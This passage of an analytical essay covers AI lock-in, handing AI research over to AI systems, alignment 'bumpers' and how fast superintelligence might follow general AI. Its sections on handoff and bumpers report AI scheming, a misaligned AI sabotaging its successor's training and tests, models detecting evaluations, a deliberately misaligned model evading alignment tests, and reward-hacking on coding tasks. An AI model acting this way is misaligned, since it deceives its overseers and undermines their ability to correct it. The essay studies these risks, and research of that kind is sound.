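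Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of economic disempowerment. In the milder case, people stay rich through investments or government payments but lose their say over what the economy does. Growth might look excellent, and few people might notice the loss. In the severe case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy. Past regimes could be very cruel, but they depended on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. An economy and army run by AI would remove that dependence, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. Aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss.

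The argument identifies real incentives, but it explains less well why people would fail to respond while they still owned most of the wealth and controlled the armed forces. People can do little of the work and still have power, as many landlords and pensioners do. The philosophical critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress paused halfway, people might have time to write new rules while companies and governments still needed people. But they might feel little urgency to use that time if the economy were booming.

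Competition may therefore make deliberate lock-in less likely, but a stable order could still emerge. In the severe version of this scenario, people end up in a permanent order that nobody planned.

### How starting points wash out

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill answer the objection that later events will wash out the effects of early choices. They define a persistent state as a set of possible conditions of the world such that, once the world is in the set, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. If the world could soon enter one of several persistent states, and some are much better than others, then changing the odds between them would have effects that do not wash out quickly.

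This definition is broader than it may sound because it uses expected time. A regime with a 99% chance of falling within a century would still count as persistent if it had a 1% chance of lasting ten billion years, because its expected lifetime would be about 100 million years. A stable state, unlike a merely persistent one, has to be very likely to last.

A small model shows how quickly influence can fade. Suppose civilisation is always in one of two states, A or B. In any decade it has a chance *a* of leaving A if it is there, and a chance *b* of leaving B if it is there. To measure the influence of the starting state, take the chance of being in A after starting there, and subtract the chance of being in A after starting in B. After one decade, these chances are 1 − *a* and *b*, so the difference is 1 − *a* − *b*. Each further decade multiplies the difference by the same amount, so after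 *t* decades it is

(1 − a − b)^t

If both chances are 1%, about 13% of the influence remains after 1,000 years. A policy that made civilisation ten percentage points more likely to start in A would make it only 1.3 points more likely to be in A at that point. After 10,000 years, about two billionths of the influence remains. If both chances are one in a million, 99.98% remains after 1,000 years and about 82% after a million.

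The starting point has a permanent effect only if both states last. Suppose civilisation can never leave B, so *b* is zero, but has a 1% chance of leaving A each decade. If it starts in A, it has a 37% chance of still being there after 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 10,000 years. It eventually ends up in B, and the starting point affects only how long that takes. Extinction is permanent, for example, but today's efforts to prevent it can have a permanent effect only if civilisation is able to survive for a very long time when they succeed.

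When an open world can fall into either of two inescapable states, a change in the early odds can permanently change the final odds. Suppose that in the decade after general AI arrives, there is a 30% chance of entering a good state, a 20% chance of entering a bad one, and a 50% chance that things stay open. If the open worlds later split evenly between the two states, the final odds are 55% good and 45% bad. If better preparation moves two percentage points from bad to good in that first decade, the final odds become 57% good and 43% bad. If it only moves those two points from bad to open, half of them still end up bad, and the final odds are 56% good and 44% bad.

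### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a continuous version of this idea to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He imagines that a project makes a good state, such as the survival of civilisation, slightly more likely a thousand years from now. Later events could then cancel the project's effect. A war might destroy the civilisation it saved, or another intelligent species might have replaced us anyway. If such events occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the expected value of the project is

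EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where *p* is the project's effect on the chance of being in the good state, *v(t)* is how much better that state is per year at time *t*, and e^(−rt) is the chance that no cancelling event has yet happened. Time runs from a thousand years hence until the universe, or the solar system, can no longer support life.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. For work against existential risks, he deliberately picks a very low estimate of the benefit. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p*, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is 2 in 100 trillion.

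If people eventually settle other star systems, the work on existential risk still does more good as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so the distant future matters a great deal. If people stay on Earth, cancelling events must happen less often than about once every 83 million years, which Tarsney considers a very demanding condition. But the Earthbound result depends heavily on his pessimistic inputs. If $1 million bought a one in ten billion improvement, and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the work would do more good even with a cancelling event about every 170 years.

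Uncertainty about the rate strengthens the longtermist case. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million per year. After 10,000 years, the chance that no cancelling event has happened is about 50%, nearly all of it because the rate might be the lower one. Using the average of the two rates would give a chance of less than 1%. Tarsney finds that even a one in a thousand chance of space settlement, combined with a one in a thousand chance that *r* would then be no more than one in a million, makes the risk work about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. He is uneasy about this result because it depends on very unlikely events with enormous benefits. People who refuse to base decisions on such events can reasonably reject the conclusion.

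Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, and easier to achieve later if the first attempt fails, so *r* may be much higher for them. This may be the paper's most important point for early choices about AI. However, *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events other than existential catastrophes can also have effects on astronomical timescales. History supports Tarsney's view, since people have overturned many institutions but have never reversed an extinction. But history would stop being a good guide if AI enforcement worked roughly as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could. In that case, *r* would fall over time, and a model with a constant rate would understate how long changes to institutions and values last.

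### Replies to the sceptics

Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might end. A country that developed AI able to automate science a few months before its rivals might soon have the equivalent of a several-century lead. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy instead of competing, perhaps with some way to enforce the deal. Or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. Like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, he adds that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in for good.

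MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay on path-dependence that the usual long-run reason to prevent AI takeover depends on comparing surviving civilisations. AI systems that overthrew humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so calling takeover bad in the long run means judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours. People lose this reason to prevent takeover if they think that preventing extinction has lasting effects but that nobody can predict whether one surviving civilisation will be better than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow a judgement about AI takeover while ruling out one about whether an American-led or a Chinese-led world would be better.

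Even the value of preventing extinction depends on what would happen otherwise. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species on Earth would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50%. If these estimates are right and the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

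A sceptic could reply that human-led futures resemble one another much more than any of them resembles an AI-led one, which would make the takeover comparison easier. MacAskill, however, expects human-led futures to differ dramatically in value. The sceptic could instead accept the argument and stop treating AI takeover as a special long-run concern, but still oppose it because it would be terrible for people alive at the time. The argument does not address Tarsney's doubt, which is about whether differences last rather than whether anyone can tell which are good.

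### Which outcomes could last?

Several outcomes could plausibly be stable, though for different reasons and with different weak points.

| Outcome | Likely status | What could end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Stable | Another species or aliens might build a new civilisation, but humans would not return |
| AI takeover | Plausibly stable | Fighting among AI systems, or drift in their goals |
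| Permanent hegemon (one dominant power) | Plausibly stable | Internal drift, a successful rebellion, or a decision to give up power |
| Balance of powers | Plausibly stable if attack stays difficult | A new weapon that favours attackers, or a broken treaty |
| Unlimited competition | Rulers change, but values may settle | A world government, a firm agreement or strong defences |
| Mild disempowerment, with people rich but losing influence | Transitional | People take back control, or lose what remains of it |
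| A race between AI developers | Transitional | One side wins, both sides agree to stop, or progress runs out |

A balance of powers would lock in less than a hegemon would, because each society could keep changing within its borders, but a hegemon would be a single point of failure. If Hanson is right about alien competitors, they might eventually disrupt any of these outcomes.

A permanently open future may need protection too. Karnofsky suggests that people might deliberately preserve real diversity and unpredictability through measures that prevent both lock-in and runaway competition. Those measures would have to outlast everyone who wanted to remove them, so even a civilisation that wanted to keep changing forever might need a few permanent rules.

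## Why might the arrival of general AI be the decisive period?

The arrival of general AI might be the decisive period because people may make very few of the later choices themselves. A superintelligence might overturn whatever general AI had settled, but by the time one is close, people may have let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors and of deciding strategy, a step known as the handoff. People would then not have to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a first generation of AI that is aligned, competent and wise enough to align the next one.

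*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) defines the handoff as complete only when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises AI research. The companies have gone furthest in handing over the work itself. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code. The companies have gone least far in handing over decisions, since people still set the broad direction and approve steps such as large training runs and releases. But the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028. If they are right, people have only a year or two left to do alignment work themselves.

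### What developers would hand over

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discussed how to make a handoff go well in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They imagine giving AI systems three jobs: building more capable and aligned successors, dealing with outside dangers such as a reckless rival or an engineered pandemic, and deciding strategy, including when to slow down. People would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the rest of space, and the AI systems would try to keep those options open. The systems would also have to stay "corrigible", meaning they obey and are honest with a chosen group of people, and let that group change them or shut them down.

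The systems must not be scheming, which means hiding their real aims while waiting for a chance to gain power. Most of the essay assumes developers have solved this problem separately. That is a big assumption, because Greenblatt and Stastny think scheming would account for most of the remaining risk at a careful company with months of lead time.

The systems also need good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent, such as whether it is safe to build a stronger model this month. Greenblatt and Stastny would probably accept judgement as good as that of the best human safety experts. Those experts disagree sharply, but Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AI systems could do enough research to resolve many of the disputes. Weaker judgement that is still within the range of thoughtful experts might make the work several times slower without greatly raising the risk.

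Finally, the systems must stay aligned through an enormous amount of work. In the essay's scenario, thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies run at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. Four months at that speed is nearly 17 years of work for each copy. An AI that behaves well for a week could still drift out of alignment over 17 years, or the copies could persuade one another of strange beliefs.

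Greenblatt and Stastny consider a rushed handoff extremely risky and would much rather have more time. They recommend it when rivals are close behind and nobody can secure a longer delay. They also mention pausing for several decades or running human minds as software, but expect both to be harder to achieve.

### Handing over at the minimum capability

To reduce the danger of a handoff, Greenblatt and Stastny recommend not waiting for a more capable AI than the task requires. They would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy, and probably no more capable than top human experts. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme, and people can check their work more easily. People also have a slightly better chance of recovering if something goes wrong.

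A stronger system would work faster, but this may not save much time. Suppose people need four months to prepare for the handoff, and the AI systems then do work that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed, that work takes one month. At 500 times human speed, it takes little more than a day. The stronger system saves about a month out of five, but people have to trust something they understand less well. The first systems can also decide whether to hand over to something stronger, and because they work faster, they can give that decision much more thought than people could in the same time.

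A related plan asks the leading company to stop improving general capabilities once it reaches this minimum, much as Nick Bostrom argues for a pause once general AI exists. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the company would spend most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy and leave the rest for the AI systems to use after the handoff. Greenblatt and his coauthors expect real companies to do worse, scaling past the minimum while insisting that people are in charge, until the people are too slow to follow what is happening. One reason is that a handoff sounds more frightening than training a stronger model, even when it is safer.

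A handoff might require very capable AI, perhaps a system that learns from scarce data as efficiently as a top expert. Such a system could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so it might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that a handoff does not require this kind of learning, but they are not confident. If they are wrong, there may never be a comfortable stage at which AI is good enough to take over the work but still weak enough for people to check.

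### The Basin of Good Deference

The first systems do not have to be perfect if each generation improves the next. Greenblatt and Stastny say that an AI is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so without causing a catastrophe. In the same way, a marble dropped anywhere inside the rim of a bowl rolls to the bottom, but one dropped outside the rim rolls away.

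For example, suppose each generation removes half of the misalignment it inherits but adds new faults equal to a fifth of the inherited amount. Misalignment then falls by 30% each generation, and after ten generations about 3% of the original amount is left. If each generation instead removes a fifth and adds half, misalignment grows by 30% each time and reaches nearly 14 times the original amount after ten generations.

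This example leaves out the rim of the bowl. A badly aligned AI will probably be worse at finding faults in its successor, or less willing to fix them, so the rate of correction should depend on how much misalignment there already is. Call that amount *e*, and suppose that from one generation to the next it changes like this:

e(next) = e × (½ + e)

Misalignment shrinks if it starts below 0.5 and grows if it starts above. Two projects that start at 0.45 and 0.55 might look identical in every test on the day of the handoff, but after five generations, misalignment has fallen to 0.24 in the first and risen to 1.12 in the second.

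Nobody can measure misalignment on a scale like this, but the same pattern would hold for any process with a threshold. Extra work before the handoff matters a great deal if it carries a system across the threshold. It matters much less if the system was already well past the threshold, or too far short of it for the extra work to close the gap.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which misalignment might compound from one AI to the next. A misaligned AI that runs research could tamper with the data used to train its successor and sabotage the tests that would reveal the damage. The successor would then inherit the fault and be better at hiding it.

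Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists but do not know how hard it is to reach. They tentatively estimate that the AI systems, if they get a good start, would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with about a month of lead time. The systems might gain more time by making deals with rivals or giving them better alignment methods. But staying in the basin could take a lot of effort, possibly ten times as much as improving capabilities.

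The summary of the AI 2040 roadmap is far gloomier. It describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely result for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, even if the company follows the plan. These views are compatible if most of the danger comes from failing to get a good start. Suppose the chance of a good start is 45%, a good start leads to success 90% of the time, and a bad start always ends in takeover. The overall chance of success is then about 40%. Raising the chance of a good start by ten percentage points would add nine points to it, whereas guaranteeing success after a good start would add only four and a half. The numbers are illustrative, but anyone who accepts both views has a reason to focus on the period before the handoff.

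### Can AI do research that people cannot check?

There is some evidence that one model can improve the alignment of another. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce the ten faults in their study. After training on only about 2,400 examples, it scored close to the released model on those faults. This was a single step, and people had already defined the faults and could measure them. A handoff would need many steps and would involve some faults nobody had thought of.

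Less encouragingly, OpenAI has disclosed that its Astra model consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capabilities tasks, as Alexa Pan noted on the Redwood Research blog in November 2026. If this gap persists, AI will speed up building successors more than aligning them, and each generation will have less time to correct the last one's mistakes.

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have a more basic objection to automating safety research, which is the main plan at many AI companies. People want AI's help with alignment because they do not know how to do it, so they cannot tell good work from bad when they train the AI, and it will learn to repeat their mistakes. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises this as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Bowkis and colleagues point out that systems that share weights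 and training data tend to make the same errors, so having many AIs check one another's research may not help much.

Greenblatt and Stastny take some hope from human experts in confusing fields, the best of whom do decent work even though they also learn from imperfect feedback. They suggest an experiment in which developers would train an AI under deliberately poor supervision on tasks the developers can actually check, then see whether it learned to do the tasks well or only to satisfy the supervisor.

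Another option is a long trial. If the AI systems will have six months to work after the handoff, a five-week trial at 50 times human speed would cover nearly five years of work. But people might need years to judge five years of conceptual research, which Greenblatt and Stastny regard as the main difficulty in testing. Developers could easily approve a handoff because the research looked impressive.

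*Can we safely automate alignment research?* says there is "a real shot" at doing so, but that failure is plausible too. It proposes first using AI to do a huge amount of non-conceptual alignment research, then using the results to help automate the conceptual part. That would make the problem smaller, but people would still have to decide when to trust AI with the conceptual research.

### Bumpers

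Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks developers can probably align the first general AI systems without a deep theory of alignment. His essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes testing a model for misalignment in several largely independent ways. If a test finds signs of it, developers look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. They continue until the warning signs stop, or until repeated failures convince them they need another plan. After release, they keep watching the system for problems the tests missed.

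Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions of the model, found them cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

Bowman hypothesizes that this process will probably end after fairly few attempts, and that a model that gets through will very likely be aligned. He assumes that ordinary training might well produce a misaligned model, which is why bumpers are needed. He also assumes that existing methods can produce an aligned one without a breakthrough, that some known technique would reveal a dangerous fault before it did irreversible harm, and that researchers will not soon have a theory that can reliably predict whether an attempt at alignment will work.

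Several imperfect tests can together catch most dangerous faults if they fail independently. If each of six such tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance that all six miss it is about 7 in 10,000. But if 5% of dangerous faults are of a kind that every test misses, at least 5% will get through.

Passing the tests is also weaker evidence of alignment when alignment is harder to achieve. Suppose the tests catch 99% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has a 99% chance of being aligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, that chance falls to about 50%, and the developer will need about 50 attempts to get a model that passes.

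Repeated attempts can also weaken the tests, because each round favours models that happen to evade them. Bowman thinks a developer with an excellent set of tests might be able to repeat the process thousands of times. With only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of attempts might be too many.

Recent evidence makes the assumption about detection look weaker. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour. Standard alignment tests also failed to distinguish ordinary released models from "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Bowman recommends exercises of this kind, and writes that if a misaligned model got past all the bumpers, that would call the bumpers into question. A full set of bumpers would include more than the standard tests, so their failure does not refute his proposal.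 But a company that wants to rely on bumpers should have to show that its own would have caught Hacker-Opus.

Bowman limits his claim to AI roughly as capable as human experts. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade the tests in ways nobody had imagined, and today's alignment methods might not work on superintelligence. He hopes that early systems will have automated much of safety research by then. Bumpers would therefore be a starting point for the handoff, and later generations would have to find something better.

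### Which problems can wait?

If the first generation of general AI is good enough, it could help with much more than alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers the view that people should therefore work only on alignment for now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over regardless of what else people had done, and an aligned one could solve the other problems for them.

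MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for AI to help solve them. For example, there is less reason to search for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it much faster. They also expect nanotechnology, and technology that can change people's preferences, to arrive late enough for AI advisers to help with their dangers.

Other problems may arise before there are AI advisers who could solve them. Seizing a country would be easier for an AI with the help of people who already have money, political office or soldiers, so such people might use AI to do it before any AI could do it alone. A later superintelligence might be able to restore the old balance of power, but it would belong to the people who had upset that balance.

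Power could also become concentrated without a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two economies whose growth keeps accelerating, so that each has the size e^(t²) at time *t* on its own path. If one is a single unit of time ahead of the other, it is larger by a factor of

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is 2.7 times as large at first, 20 times as large after one unit of time, and 148 times as large after two. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay at 2.7. It is uncertain whether AI would make growth accelerate in this way, but if it did, a modest lead could become overwhelming before people agreed on how to respond.

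A country could extend such a lead by claiming resources in space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built large industries elsewhere in the solar system could dominate everyone else without attacking them. Countries could postpone part of this problem by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, then using AI advice later to work out a fair division. But they would need to make this agreement early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

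Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence and controlling everything, and its rival has an 80% chance. The first would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share to an 80% risk of getting nothing. The second may also prefer a guaranteed 80% share to a 20% risk of getting nothing. After the race, the winner has no reason to share. Similarly, almost all Americans might now support rules that stop any small group from taking complete control of the government, but some may change their minds once they see that they could be in the group.

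People also need to decide early what character AI advisers should have, because it will affect all the advice that follows. An adviser might flatter a president and help him stay in power, or it might question his plans and refuse to help with a power grab. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its developer has told it to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Later systems could suggest a better rule, but by then the president might be relying on the old one.

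Much of this also depends on who is in office. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in their jobs when general AI arrives.

### Policy between general AI and superintelligence

Governments may have to make these decisions under very difficult conditions. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the greatest danger between the widespread use of general AI and the arrival of superintelligence, when AI will matter so much to voters that governments will consider drastic measures, but will also be disrupting the political process needed to decide on them.

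Leicht expects three problems. Office workers who lose their jobs may demand benefits that the state cannot sustain or a crackdown on AI. Countries without access to the best AI may fear falling behind permanently and attack before their rivals get stronger. And legislators who struggled to understand social media will have to keep up with much faster changes. Leicht compares this period to building a dam, because engineers can do little but watch once they have poured the concrete and diverted the river.

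He advises waiting to write detailed policies on superintelligence until people know more about it. For now, he would prepare for job losses, give more countries access to advanced AI and help officials understand the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want officials to get used to AI advice early, but they would settle more of the specific rules in advance.

The disagreement depends partly on how quickly superintelligence follows general AI. Leicht assumes the gap will probably be years, and says most of his argument does not apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. If the gap were only a few months, a legislature that waited for general AI before discussing superintelligence would probably not pass anything in time. Leicht also thought proposals on the right scale would become politically viable only after companies had deployed general AI widely. But by November 2026, as Pistillo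 and colleagues note, policymakers already had proposals for emergency orders and for pacing frontier AI development. Having these proposals makes it easier to start early, but doesn't ensure that the early ideas are good.

### Would the people in control want repairs?

An AI wise enough to align its successors might also be able to fix a bad treaty, divide space more fairly or rewrite a flawed constitution. If so, early mistakes might be temporary, and the period around general AI would matter less than it seems.

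This is a good argument about mistakes that everyone regrets. If an AI found that a treaty was making every country that had signed it poorer, a proposal to fix the treaty would probably meet little resistance. But those in control have to want the repair. A dictator who used AI to seize power would not consider the dictatorship a mistake, and a misaligned AI that had taken over would not want anyone to correct its goals. The corrigible systems that Greenblatt and Stastny hope for would obey whoever controls them, so they could repair only what those people allowed.

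The same problem could arise inside an AI company. An honest AI might tell the company's leaders that they have been reckless and should slow down. The leaders could ignore this advice, or train the next model not to give it. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. Better advice might not change these leaders' minds, because they could fully understand the risk and still prefer to take it.

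Suppose later AI could repair nine out of ten early mistakes, but the people in control would let it do so only half the time. More than half of the mistakes would remain. The prospect of later repairs would therefore reduce the value of early work by a little under half, which is substantial but far from enough to justify waiting. Early choices also help determine who will be in control, and therefore how often they will allow repairs.

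## How long would the period between general AI and superintelligence last?

If superintelligence arrived a few weeks after general AI, people could do very little in between. Training a new model from scratch takes months, so any mistake in the first general systems would probably still be there when far stronger ones replaced them. If the gap lasted ten years, there would be time for several elections, and for researchers to give up on one approach to alignment and try another.

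Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a few months would probably be too short. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said he expected developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. A capable misaligned AI might also hide its faults, so quick rounds of testing and repair could miss the worst ones.

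### The feedback loop

The length of this period depends on how much more capable superintelligence is than general AI and how fast AI improves between the two. Once AI can do AI research, a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. If these researchers find a way to do the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many, and the larger team looks for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

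Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work of a given quality a company gets from a fixed amount of compute. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress speeds up without any new chips. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

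Suppose the first doubling takes a month. The time to reach larger improvements would then be:

| r | Thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) | Millionfold improvement (twenty doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 91 years |

The distance to superintelligence greatly affects how long this period lasts below the threshold, but hardly matters above it, at least until software approaches its physical limits. A company would buy many more chips long before 91 years had passed, so the 91-year figure only shows how badly progress would stall if it depended on software alone.

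### Davidson and Houlden's model

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden published a fuller version of this model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* It starts when AI can fully automate AI research. They assumed that this automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than its recent pace, that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

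They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means roughly a tenfold gain, which is the recent rate from better software and more chips combined. Three years of progress is therefore a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. In the example with r at 1.5, that takes under five months. With r at 0.7, the first year brings between five and six doublings, or about 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate. So automation could shorten the gap even if the feedback loop never sustained itself.

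GPT-4 was the leading model at the end of 2023. If systems that already match skilled people improved as much as AI did in the three years from then to the end of 2026, the result could plausibly be superintelligence, but nobody can reliably measure how much improvement superintelligence would require.

Some evidence supports the range for r. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimate of software's limits is much more of a guess. Davidson interviewed people about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a reply to critics, he accepted that the real uncertainty is far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

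### Experiments need compute too

AI researchers would have to test their ideas by training models, and the number of chips would grow much more slowly than the number of AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

If compute for experiments replaces human work in the earlier formula for partly automated research, the formula shows how this could slow progress. A hundredfold increase in AI labour alone would not quite double research output. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If compute for experiments grew that fast alongside the hundredfold increase in labour, output would rise nearly fivefold over the year, but further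 increases in labour would add almost nothing.

This formula assumes that careful thought is a poor substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis suggested that labour can replace compute fairly easily, but another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, suggested that it can't. The data could hardly settle the question, since they cover only four companies and come from before AI agents did much research.

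OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a more recent survey, asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They apparently valued the agents highly, but valued a given percentage of compute more than the same percentage of staff.

Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and test more ideas on small models. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to repeat a given kind of experiment. But results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster at the largest scales than at small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm would bring no benefit until the company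 had enough compute to use it.

Training time is a separate constraint. If superintelligence takes four more generations of models and each training run lasts three months, the runs alone take a year. If more efficient software makes each run half as long as the one before, they take less than six months. A gap of only a few weeks therefore looks unlikely if several new models are necessary, but a gap of less than a year is still quite possible.

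Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until somebody improves the other process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. A month of large gains would therefore be weak evidence that the next month's gains would be as large.

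### What happened in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, but the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is also weak evidence of how much faster research was going, because an AI could lead a quarter of the projects while the rest limited the overall pace.

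METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the speed more directly by reviewing Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much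 of this.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason through long problems. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025, which may be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account, since it found that reasoning models had driven an acceleration on three of four measures of capability. A single doubling in the rate of improvement fits both this explanation and a strengthening feedback loop, but Anthropic's rate should stay roughly constant from now on if nostalgebraist is right and keep rising if a feedback loop is getting stronger.

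OpenAI's figures show a much sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

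This does not mean that AI became seven times faster at improving itself. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated human research all at once. OpenAI similarly gives most of the credit to long-term research and spending on compute, and only part of it to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

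Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

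Kaplan's figures on compute bear more directly on the length of the gap. He says that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. The largest training runs had probably passed that level a year earlier. This suggests that better software can improve AI a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as one would expect if experiments were the bottleneck.

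### Was the loop sustaining itself?

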